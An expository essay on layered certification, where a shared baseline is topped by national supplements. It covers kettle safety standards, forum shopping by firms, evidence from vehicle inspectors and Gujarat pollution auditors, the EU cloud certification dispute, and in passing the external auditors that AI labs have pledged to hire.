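# Common baselines with stricter national layers in the certification of AI safety

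## Certification, baselines and national supplements

Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product, service or organisation meets set requirements. Most countries rely on it for goods whose dangers a buyer cannot see, such as electrical appliances, medical devices and cars. In a layered certification scheme, countries share one set of requirements, called the baseline, and each may add a national supplement of further requirements for its own market. Ideally, the maker proves compliance with the baseline once and then has to prove only that it meets each country's supplement.

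Whether national supplements improve safety is an open question. A supplement may catch dangers that the baseline does not cover, but it may also make a firm repeat a test that its product has already passed. Where a certificate from any participating country is accepted in all of them, firms have a reason for forum shopping, or choosing the authority or certifier they expect to be the most lenient.

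The question now matters for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the deadlines concerns a common list of requirements or a check on the auditors. A month before the White House announcement, in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) had asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a firm that sells accredited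 AI audits. The European Union and several US states also have their own AI laws, so one company may soon have to give similar evidence to several authorities.

Hiring auditors this early reverses the usual order. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series by CDEI, a UK government centre for data and AI policy, draws on interviews about fields from aerospace to medical devices. In all of these fields, certification was among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment.

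### One kettle, from requirement to shop

An electric kettle goes through every step that later matters for harder products, starting with a written requirement. *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the international safety standard for appliances that heat liquids, including kettles of up to ten litres. The 2024 edition introduced limits on surface temperature and requirements for the strength of kettle handles. The standard also has declared gaps, and in general it does not cover children playing with the appliance. Such gaps limit what any later certificate can mean. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, meeting it does not show that the pot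 is electrically safe.

A laboratory then fills the kettle to its rated capacity, closes the lid, switches it on and measures how hot it gets. It uses salt water for the spillage test. The resulting report is evidence for a later verdict.

The verdict takes the form of a certificate, which the IEC itself does not issue. A certifier, which can be a private firm or a public authority, does the assessment and issues the certificate. A maker may also vouch for its own kettle in a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where a defect would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, an outside consultant who acts for the maker and under its control still counts as the maker. An AI company's external auditor is therefore a certifier only if the company does not control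 the work and the auditor issues a statement about requirements set beforehand.

An assurance level is a grade that indicates how deep an assessment went and how much confidence it supports. A kettle's certificate would have a low level if the assessor had only read the maker's file, and a higher one if the assessor had run the tests independently and inspected the factory.

The laboratory tests a sample, and certifiers infer that the thousands of kettles the factory makes afterwards also meet the requirements. Car regulators rely on the same inference in type approval, which is official permission, given before sale, for every vehicle or part built to a tested design. The inference fails if the factory switches to a cheaper handle. Certifiers or authorities therefore also take certified kettles from shops, test them again, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the kettles no longer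 meet the requirements. ISO/IEC calls this repeated checking surveillance.

Accreditation is the checking and licensing of certifiers themselves. ISO/IEC says a certifier must demonstrate competence, impartiality and consistent operation. At the top of this chain, accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors and evaluate one another as peers, according to Carnahan and Phelps. Their long-standing international association, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), closed on 1 January 2026, and a notice on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. In some fields, a government fills the accreditor's role. The US workplace safety agency recognises private testing bodies only if they meet two international standards and the agency's own policies, so the rules for certifiers can also combine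 a common baseline with a national supplement.

### Four ways to divide the work between countries

Suppose the kettle's maker wants to sell in five countries. If each runs a separate national scheme, the maker must deal with five sets of requirements, five laboratories and five certificates. Each government keeps full control, but the result is fragmentation, meaning that the same product needs several assessments and nobody can reuse the evidence from one in another. Different rules alone do not cause this. If all five countries accepted one laboratory's measurements, the maker would face five rulebooks but little duplicate work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented. Firms are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

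In a second arrangement the five countries agree on a floor, a common rule that each of them may exceed, and add supplements to it. The CB Scheme for electrical goods comes close. IECEE, the IEC's certification system, runs it, and IECEE's *About the CB Scheme*, written around 2008, contains the procedure:

1. The maker applies to one national certifier of its choice.
2. That certifier has the kettle tested against the IEC standard and, if the maker asks, against the differences that the destination countries have declared.
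3. It issues a certificate and a detailed report, with a supplement on the national differences.
4. Certifiers in the destination countries review the papers and may ask for a sample, to make sure it is the same kettle. They normally run no further tests, and the scheme encourages them to finish within 15 working days.

Incremental assessment means testing only what a national supplement adds and reusing the baseline's evidence for the rest. Intertek, a testing company, advises that the first certifier should deal with national differences during the original tests, since these differences can otherwise delay approval abroad.

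The CB Scheme does not quite guarantee a minimum standard, though. Among the national differences that IEC lists, Japan bans thin supply cords on appliances that draw more than six amperes, which is stricter than the common text, but it also allows longer cords and drops one of the tests for abnormal operation. An appliance built only for Japan can thus exceed the international standard on one point and fall short of it on another. To guarantee a minimum, the scheme would need a rule that prevents countries from weakening the common requirements.

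A ceiling is a common rule that countries or states may not exceed. A kettle maker, for example, would face one list of requirements and one round of tests, and no government could add new demands. In the United States, federal law can create a ceiling by overriding state law, which is called preemption. World Trade Organization rules have a similar but milder effect. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, members may not apply assessment procedures more strictly than they need to for adequate confidence, given the risks.

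If countries cannot exceed the common rule, any gap in it stays open everywhere until the rule changes, which can take a long time. The previous edition of the IEC's kettle standard dates from 2012, was amended in 2016 and 2018, and was replaced in 2024. The responsible committee recommends that countries adopt the new text between 12 and 36 months after publication. Kettles change slowly enough for these delays to be tolerable, but AI models change too quickly.

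Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's certificates without repeating the assessment. Governments can make such agreements, and certifiers or accreditors can make similar ones among themselves. The CB Scheme uses mutual recognition only for the shared part. In full mutual recognition, the five countries keep no supplements, so a certificate from any one of them admits the kettle to the other four. This is the cheapest arrangement for the maker, but it also depends the most on the weakest certifier in the group, because that certifier's approval counts as much as any other's.

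Faveri and colleagues expect consistent rules across countries to help prevent "regulatory venue shopping" by international firms. That seems only partly right. If all five countries adopt the same text, the maker gains nothing by choosing between rulebooks, but it can still gain by choosing whoever interprets the text most leniently.

### What a second layer can catch

Supplements differ in what they ask for, and much confusion comes from treating them alike.

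Some national supplements set a stricter limit on the same test. If a country wants the outside of a kettle to stay cooler than the baseline requires, the certifier can take the temperature from the existing report and compare it with the lower limit. This takes almost no extra work, provided that the report contains measurements and not just a pass. However, a stricter limit cannot reveal a hazard that the test doesn't measure.

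Other supplements require additional tests or examinations, though the baseline's evidence remains usable. Australia and New Zealand, for example, add requirements for construction and abnormal operation for all-in-one appliances without a pressure-cooker function. There may be good local reasons for such additions. IECEE keeps a separate category for national conditions that cannot change even over a long period, such as climate or the way a country earths its electrical supply, and these conditions may make the same appliance less safe in one country than in another.

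The last group consists of conditions unrelated to technical safety, such as who owns the supplier. For example, a government could require that only domestically owned firms sell kettles. A certifier would then have to check who owns each firm, but this would not make the kettles less likely to scald anyone. Such a condition may serve another purpose, such as keeping a foreign government from pressuring a supplier, and should be judged on that purpose. It should not count as evidence that the product works safely.

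For supplements that do concern technical safety, some arithmetic helps. Let b be the share of serious defects that the baseline catches, and s the share that the supplement would catch on its own. If the supplement is independent, meaning that it is as good at finding the defects the baseline missed as at finding any others, the two together catch

1 − (1 − b)(1 − s).

In an invented example, the baseline catches 60 of 100 serious defects (b = 0.6) and the supplement catches half of the remaining 40 (s = 0.5), which raises the total to 80, or 0.8. If the supplement only repeats the baseline's tests, the maker pays for a second round that finds no new defects, and the total stays at 0.6.

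Independence is a strong assumption, and real supplements can do better or worse than it predicts. If the supplement catches a share g of the 40 missed defects, the total is b + (1 − b)g. This share is low when the two laboratories think alike. If both test a kettle with a careful adult in mind, both will miss what happens when a child plays with it. With g = 0.1 the total is 0.64, hardly better than with no supplement. A country that studies the baseline's omissions and aims its tests at them can do better than independence predicts. In the best case, a supplement with s = 0.5 would catch all 40 missed defects, plus 10 that the baseline had also caught.

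Repeating the same tests at a second laboratory can expose a first one that measured badly or cheated. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the first laboratory did its job. But this is a check on the certifier, and retesting a few kettles at random should achieve much of it without a second full assessment of every model.

A supplement can also be a way to test a rule before it enters the baseline. CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, approved the IEC's 2012 kettle standard with "common modifications" as *EN 60335-2-15:2016* (2016). For the 2024 edition, IECEE's *IEC 60335-2-15:2024* (2024) lists group differences for 34 countries, from Iceland to Turkey, so several states can share a supplement. An older European edition, in DKE's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke*, with an amendment from 2012, already contained new provisions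 on external surface temperatures. The IEC introduced its own surface temperature limits in 2024. This order does not prove that the IEC borrowed from Europe, but it is consistent with one region trying a stricter rule and others adopting it later, which a ceiling on requirements would have prevented.

### Four questions for any layered scheme

Whether a scheme's second layer adds safety or paperwork depends on who may add requirements, who chooses the certifier, whether evidence is reused, and who checks the certifier. Readers can learn little about this from the scheme's label.

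Any member country may add requirements for the kettle, as long as it declares them to IECEE for publication. The maker chooses the certifier, which is convenient but could lead to forum shopping.

The rules of IECEE (2025) oblige active member countries to reuse evidence, by requiring them to have a way to recognise the scheme's certificates under at least three standards. Every three years, members report that they still follow the rules on recognition, and any member may challenge another to prove it. The rules make an exception where national regulations prevent recognition, but the member must declare this.

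The check on certifiers is the hardest part to judge. Teams from other certifiers and laboratories in the scheme visit each applicant and assess its competence. These assessors know the work better than any outsider would, but they also need the bodies they assess to accept their own certificates. The scheme's most permissive testing procedure, as IECEE described it around 2008, shows how much the scheme relies on these assessors. The manufacturer's own staff test the kettle on the manufacturer's equipment and sign the report. The certifier, which has assessed the laboratory beforehand and keeps it under surveillance, verifies the report but does not have to witness any tests.

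## Why firms choose lenient certifiers, and what stops them

A firm has a reason to look for a lenient certifier if it chooses and pays the certifier, buyers see only the certificate, and every market must accept that certificate. A certifier that fails many products will then lose clients to one that fails few. This can happen without bribery, because a certifier can settle each doubtful point in the client's favour.

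Public authorities may also want more business. In *Forum Selling*, Reilly and Klerman (2016) describe how some judges want to hear more cases, for reasons such as prestige, local benefits or re-election. Where plaintiffs can choose the court, these judges have an incentive to make the law friendlier to plaintiffs. A national authority that depends on application fees, or hopes to attract an industry, has much the same incentive to be lenient with applicants.

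### Five authorities and one certificate

In a hypothetical group of five countries, the national authorities catch 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40 per cent of serious defects. If each country relies on its own authority, its buyers get that authority's level of protection. If firms can choose any authority under mutual recognition, a firm that wants the easiest route applies to the fifth, and buyers in all five countries get 40 per cent protection. Protection in the strictest country falls from 90 to 40 per cent, although its own inspectors are as good as before.

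Suppose this country adds an independent supplement that catches half of the defects the baseline misses. The fifth authority misses 60 of every 100 defects and the supplement catches 30 of those, so the share caught rises to 70 per cent. To get back to 90, the supplement would have to catch 50 of the 60. The other four markets may benefit too, since a firm that has to fix a defect for one country will often fix it in the design it sells everywhere.

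The example assumes that firms seek out leniency and that certifiers supply it. Vehicle inspections provide the best large-scale evidence on this. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Sweden regulates its inspection stations heavily and designed the market to weaken the incentive to break the rules. Even so, Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found that Swedish stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient than stations elsewhere. They used 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015, with statistical methods meant to separate the effect of competition from other differences between local markets.

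A stricter limit does not solve the problem if the same inspectors apply it. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, examines what happened when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed. The distribution of test results also had a sharp break at the legal threshold, which suggests inspectors were adjusting results. The 70 per cent in the example therefore depends on who assesses the supplement. If the firm can take it to the same lenient authority, the country may gain very little.

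### When a firm prefers a demanding certifier

An easy certificate is worth little if buyers know that it is easy. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, worked out when this concern leads a firm to a tougher certifier. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form, in which a user who adopts the product gets the benefit

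U = a + b + c.

The product has a visible appeal compared with the alternatives, a, which everyone knows, and a hidden quality, b, which nobody knows at first. The firm can make concessions to users, c, such as a lower price, but these reduce its profit. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the firm's profit relative to the users' benefit, and users know which kind they are dealing with. The firm first picks a certifier and a level of concessions. The certifier then discovers b and decides whether to endorse the product, after which users decide whether to adopt it.

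A friendly certifier sets a low pass mark, b\*. Users who see its endorsement learn only that b is at least b\*, so they adopt the product if

a + c + E[b | b ≥ b\*] ≥ 0,

where the last term is the average hidden quality of everything that passes. For any given level of concessions, the firm wants the lowest pass mark that still persuades users.

As an invented example, suppose hidden quality b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and leave out concessions. If a = 0, users will accept even a certifier that endorses everything. If a = −3, they need an average hidden quality of 3 among the endorsed products. That requires a pass mark of −4, so the firm picks a certifier that endorses 70 per cent of products. If a = −6, the pass mark has to be 2, and only 40 per cent pass. Makers of less attractive products therefore prefer tougher certifiers, and in the full model they also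 offer larger concessions.

This offers some reassurance about safety, but less than it seems to. With a = −3, half of the endorsed products leave their users worse off than if they had not adopted them. Users accept the certificate only because, on average, the benefits of the other half make up for these losses.

The firm faces pressure only because users are free to refuse. If the law makes every market accept every certificate, and buyers cannot tell certifiers apart, that pressure disappears and the firm takes the lowest pass mark on offer. The model also leaves out people who neither make nor use the product, such as those who breathe the exhaust of diesel cars that were clean only in laboratory tests. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation reduces welfare for attractive ones. I would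 not apply those conclusions to safety certificates, because users often cannot refuse a weak certificate and the product often affects other people.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As predicted, organisations friendlier to the owners of a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free patent licences. This relationship was stronger in fields with many competing organisations. The sample includes only surviving organisations, and none of the tests concerns safety, so the study supports the model's logic more than its application to the safety of products such as kettles or cars.

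### Hidden rejections and graded certificates

A firm that fails with one certifier can often try another without telling anyone. Bond issuers have paid rating agencies a break-up fee to keep an unwelcome rating unpublished. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, analysed how this secrecy affects a market with two tiers of certifier. A first-tier certifier endorses only high-quality products. A second-tier certifier endorses both high- and low-quality products, and rejects only those that nobody should buy. Firms do not know their own quality in advance. They can go straight to the second tier, which is the safer option, or try the first tier and move down if it rejects them.

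Suppose a high-quality product is worth 100 and a low-quality one 60, 30 per cent of acceptable products are high quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Trying a second certifier delays the sale, which costs the firm a tenth of the product's value.

- If every firm plays safe, a second-tier certificate is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.
- A single firm that secretly tries the first tier can then expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 72, or about 75, so it has a reason to try.
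- Once every firm does this, buyers realise that a second-tier certificate means an earlier rejection. They pay only 60 for it, and the average firm ends up with 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 60, or about 68.

If a regulator forces certifiers to disclose rejections, a firm that aims high can expect only 68 from the start, so all firms play safe and get 72. Firms gain as a group from a rule that none of them would adopt alone. First-tier certifiers would not agree on the rule either, because it would make them less attractive to firms.

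Buyers may lose from a rule that requires firms to disclose failed applications, because every product then has the same second-tier certificate and buyers can no longer tell high quality from low by the tier. This result depends on certifiers never making mistakes, and safety certifiers do make them. If each certifier independently catches a given defect 80 per cent of the time, a defective product has a 20 per cent chance of passing one assessment. A firm that can make up to three attempts in secret, without changing the product, gets it through 49 per cent of the time. The case for disclosing failed applications is therefore stronger for safety certificates than in the model by Farhi and colleagues, who note that it would also be stronger if buyers were naive.

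The model also covers certifiers that publish an exact grade instead of a pass. Grades spread when they are cheap to produce and when firms are in a hurry, because one graded assessment replaces what could be a series of applications. They also let a firm avoid the suspicion that comes with a second-tier certificate. But firms resist grades if, on average, they would lose more from a poor one than they would gain from a good one. A scheme meant to show buyers assurance levels may therefore have to make grades compulsory.

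In this model, rejections stay secret because the firm chooses the certifier. The result would be the same if buyers paid, although critics of certification often blame the fact that the firm pays.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped firms from choosing and paying their own auditors. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to send the state's environmental regulator a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues nevertheless found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable.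 Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

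1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

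Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

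The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new rules. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

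Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, since it falls to 0.11 if extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This suggests that honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it took severe action in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

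The trial cannot show which of the four parts produced the result, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all four. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its timing was not randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who faced no repeat checks could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. A country that copied only the central payment might therefore get much less than the 80 per cent.

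It also matters that a second team can repeat a pollution reading in a short visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as finance, where an auditor needs months to learn how a client works. The trial lasted two years, and they warn that auditors and checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

### The case for letting certifiers compete

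Competition among certifiers has benefits. When Sweden opened car inspection to private firms, its parliament expected lower prices and more choice with no loss of safety, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). Inspection stations compete partly on service. Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimated that owners would pay 41 kronor more, about 9 per cent of the average price, to avoid driving an extra kilometre to a station. They also cared about price and opening hours. A firm may likewise choose a certifier for its speed rather than its leniency, and a monopoly authority with a long queue keeps safe products off the market along with dangerous ones.

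But speed can come from shallower checks as well as from better staff. Farhi and colleagues extend their model to certifiers that work faster but make more mistakes. In this version, more competition makes quick assessments more likely if certifiers try to maximise market share, and slower ones more likely if they try to maximise profit.

In theory, a certifier with a record of accuracy can charge more, and will protect that record. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. But they also expect reputation to work best in concentrated markets, where each certifier has more to lose, so adding certifiers may weaken the incentive that defenders of competition rely on. Yet in the recent American experience they cite, even very concentrated markets did not keep reporting reliable without oversight.

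Reputation can keep a certifier strict only if buyers know who issued a certificate and can reject it. Failures also have to come to light while the certifier still has business to lose, and the use of industrial silicone in breast implants took years to come to light. Finally, the expected loss from exposure has to exceed the gain from leniency. A certifier that earns an extra 1 million a year by being lenient, and would lose 10 million in future business if exposed, has a financial reason to be strict only if the chance of exposure is more than 10 per cent a year. The auditors that AI companies now hire have no public record of catching or missing dangerous models, so buyers cannot yet judge them by reputation.

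## European cloud certification and the dispute over sovereignty

In 2019 the European Union set out to replace national cybersecurity schemes with common ones, which would stop firms from choosing between national rules. The attempt has stalled for cloud services, which let customers rent computing power, storage or software in remote data centres. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, released a first draft of a cloud scheme in December 2020, but the EU has yet to adopt one. Governments disagree about whether a security certificate should depend on who owns the provider and which countries' laws the provider must obey.

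### One European scheme in place of many national ones

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for European certification schemes, each for a type of digital product, service or process. Its aims include more trust in such products and an end to costly, overlapping national schemes, as Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025) explain in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*. A scheme comes about in four steps:

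1. The Commission asks ENISA to draft a scheme, usually one that it has already announced in a work programme.
2. ENISA writes the requirements and the criteria for assessing them.
3. A committee of member states' representatives gives its opinion. If it rejects the draft, the Commission must amend it or turn to an appeal committee, and a rejection there blocks the scheme.
4. Once the Commission has adopted the scheme, providers can apply for certificates, which all member states recognise.

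National schemes lose their effect where a European scheme covers the same subject matter. Member states may not create new ones for that subject matter, but certificates already issued under national schemes stay valid until they expire.

A European scheme therefore sets both the minimum and the maximum that certification can require. A government that wants a stricter condition cannot add it to the certificate later as a national supplement, so it has to get the condition into the common text or give it up. This gave governments more to lose in the cloud negotiations. If the Act had allowed supplements, they might have agreed on the technical part years ago and continued to differ on the rest.

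Each scheme uses one or more of three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. At the basic level, an assessor must at least review the technical documentation. At the substantial level, the assessor also looks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work. The high level adds penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in as a skilled attacker would. Only a national authority, or a certifier it has authorised, can issue certificates at this level.

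Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory. The NIS 2 Directive, for example, lets member states require essential bodies, such as energy companies, banks, hospitals and public administrations, to use only certified services. A condition in the cloud scheme could therefore determine which providers may sell to much of the public sector.

### Three drafts and a stalemate

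The first draft of the cloud scheme, known as EUCS, had three assurance levels and covered matters such as resilience, malware protection and encryption. Its only requirement on foreign law was that providers disclose where they kept data and which legal regimes applied to the data and to themselves.

EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, reports that after a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA for a stronger clause at the highest level. It would require providers to store and process data only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority-owned by European entities. In July 2022, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden jointly objected that this would shut out too many companies and bring political criteria into a technical scheme. France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported the clause.

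ENISA's May 2023 draft contained requirements on data location and guarantees of the primacy of European law. Twelve member states, led by the Netherlands, opposed it. The March 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty requirement and left the matter to national regulators. Major European companies condemned the change, arguing that it would expose data and split the market that the scheme was supposed to unite.

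Many also feared "certification shopping", in which providers seek certificates from the most lenient member state. Whether this would help providers depends on how countries apply the sovereignty condition. If France imposes its condition on every service that French public bodies buy, a provider cannot avoid it with a certificate from another country. But if the condition depends on which country issues the certificate, and all others must accept that certificate, any provider can avoid the French condition by getting its certificate from a permissive authority elsewhere. In both cases, providers could still look for an authority that interprets the technical requirements leniently.

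The scheme has hardly moved since. In February 2025, Euronews reported that a decision was pending with no clear timeframe (Euronews, 2025). In a December 2025 paper, seven member states complained that the Act had produced only one scheme in six years (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say*). In June 2026, the Commission announced that work on the EUCS would resume.

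### SecNumCloud and C5

Without a European scheme, providers have to deal with national ones. France's SecNumCloud, reportedly the model for the sovereignty clause, and Germany's C5 assess largely the same technical matters, including access control, encryption, physical security and incident response. Both also draw on the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Much of the evidence for one could therefore be used for the other.

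The two countries divide the work of assessment differently. In France, an evaluator approved by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, audits the service, and ANSSI decides whether it qualifies. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes the criteria but does not decide individual cases. The provider hires an auditor, normally an accounting firm, which reports either on the design of the security measures at a given date or on whether they worked over a period of months. The second kind of report is much more useful, because a rule that departing employees lose their access at once may look sound on paper while old passwords keep working for weeks.

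Because the provider chooses and pays its C5 auditor, the auditor has the incentive to be lenient described in the previous section. As a safeguard, customers can ask for the detailed report, including the exceptions the auditor found. In the French system, an authority that does not depend on the provider's fees for its survival makes the final decision.

SecNumCloud also has conditions on ownership and foreign law. Under the version that ANSSI published in 2022:

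- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent.
- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU.
- Suppliers from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service without them.

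C5 does not restrict who can own a provider. The provider discloses where it processes data and which jurisdictions apply, and the customer decides whether that is acceptable. ENISA's first proposal for the EUCS took a similar approach.

Suppose an American investor owns 30 per cent of a French cloud company whose security is excellent. The company can get a clean C5 report, but it cannot qualify for SecNumCloud until the investor sells enough shares to cut its stake to 24 per cent or less. The sale would not change the company's software. Limits on what suppliers can technically do are different, because an assessor can test whether a supplier's engineers are able to open a customer's files.

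Only a minority of the EU countries surveyed set conditions like the French ones. In an April 2026 survey of 19 countries, the regulatory research firm Cullen International (2026) found that the schemes of the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Poland and Slovakia had requirements on sovereignty, on keeping data in a given territory, or both. These requirements include caps on foreign shareholdings, a seat in the EU and legal independence from other jurisdictions. The firm counts the two kinds of requirement together in its public summary, so fewer than five of the surveyed countries may limit ownership.

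The list does not match the camps in the EUCS dispute. Germany supported the European clause but is not on the list, while Poland, which signed the 2022 protest, is. Governments may accept a condition in their own purchasing rules that they would not accept in a certificate for the whole EU. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, for instance, providers need permission from an authority to serve public administrations, but not to serve other customers.

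### Does foreign law create a risk that technical tests miss?

Supporters of sovereignty conditions argue that a provider can have perfect technical security and still have to hand over its customers' data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if the provider stores it in Europe. A penetration test would not reveal this danger, because the provider's own staff would use valid passwords to copy the data in response to a lawful order.

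This argument holds up in principle. One of the Cybersecurity Act's security objectives is to protect data against unauthorised disclosure, and when a foreign court orders a provider to disclose a European ministry's data, the ministry has not authorised it. Examining the provider's legal position can therefore reveal a problem that no technical test would. Under the earlier formula for two layers of assessment, this examination is a supplement that addresses a gap in the baseline.

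The size of the gap remains uncertain. EUISS gives no figures on how often foreign authorities obtain European data in this way. It does mention a case where the danger was a loss of service. In May 2025, Microsoft was suspected of suspending the email account of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, but its president denied that the company had cut services to the court. The case shows why governments worry, but it is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

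Ownership is also an imperfect measure of exposure. A European company with a large American subsidiary may have to obey American orders, and a European-owned service may depend on American software that needs regular updates. Some technical measures reduce the risk regardless of who owns the provider. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. But this works better for storage than for services that must process readable data, and it does not help if a foreign government orders the provider to stop serving the customer.

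American providers now sell regional cloud services that they advertise as sovereign and that formally comply with European specifications. According to EUISS, these services offer real technical protection but cannot fully remove the risk of outside interference. A provider can therefore meet the wording of a sovereignty condition while its service remains open to some of the interference the condition was meant to prevent. Governments that rely on the label would then overestimate how well they are protected.

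### What the conditions cost

Opponents make two claims, that the conditions exclude competitors and that they add no technical security.

Strict ownership limits largely exclude foreign providers. According to figures that Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65 per cent of the EU cloud market, and none of them could meet a requirement for majority European ownership in its own name. Their "sovereign" offers soften the exclusion, and governments that favour strict criteria, including France, have noticed that they do not end American dominance. Smaller foreign providers may be affected more, since they are less able to pay for a separate European operation.

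The second claim is correct for ownership limits. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants certification schemes limited to technical criteria. But the claim does not refute the supporters' argument, because they want to protect the data from lawful orders as well as from criminals.

A more serious objection is that the conditions could make customers less secure overall by keeping them from the providers best at stopping attacks. The Baltic and eastern European states, which often face Russian cyberattacks, want the most advanced protection they can buy, and American companies often supply it.

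The choice between an American and a European provider depends on how the risk of a break-in compares with the risk of a foreign order for data. In an invented example, a ministry expects 20 serious attempts to break into its systems each year. An American provider would stop 95 per cent of them and a European one 90 per cent, so the ministry can expect one successful attack a year with the American provider and two with the European one. With the American provider, it also expects a foreign order for its data once every four years.

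- If a disclosure to a foreign government does as much harm as a successful attack, the American provider is the better choice, with expected harm of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 a year against 2.
- If a disclosure does five times as much harm, the expected harm from the American provider rises to 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, and the European one is slightly better.

A museum and a foreign ministry could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same facts about the providers. This counts against requiring every applicant for the highest technical level to meet the same ownership condition. It also counts against ignoring foreign law, which some customers have good reason to care about a great deal.

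Both camps also have commercial interests. EUISS notes that the Netherlands and Poland already had agreements with large American providers, while many French companies had invested heavily to meet SecNumCloud's requirements. If the European scheme dropped the sovereignty clause, much of that investment would lose its value. Eckhardt and Hoffmann see economic advantages and disadvantages in a cloud scheme with sovereignty requirements and consider it legally problematic. As a stopgap, they suggest guidelines for sovereign cloud services and for transparency about their characteristics.

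### A new Act for technical risks only

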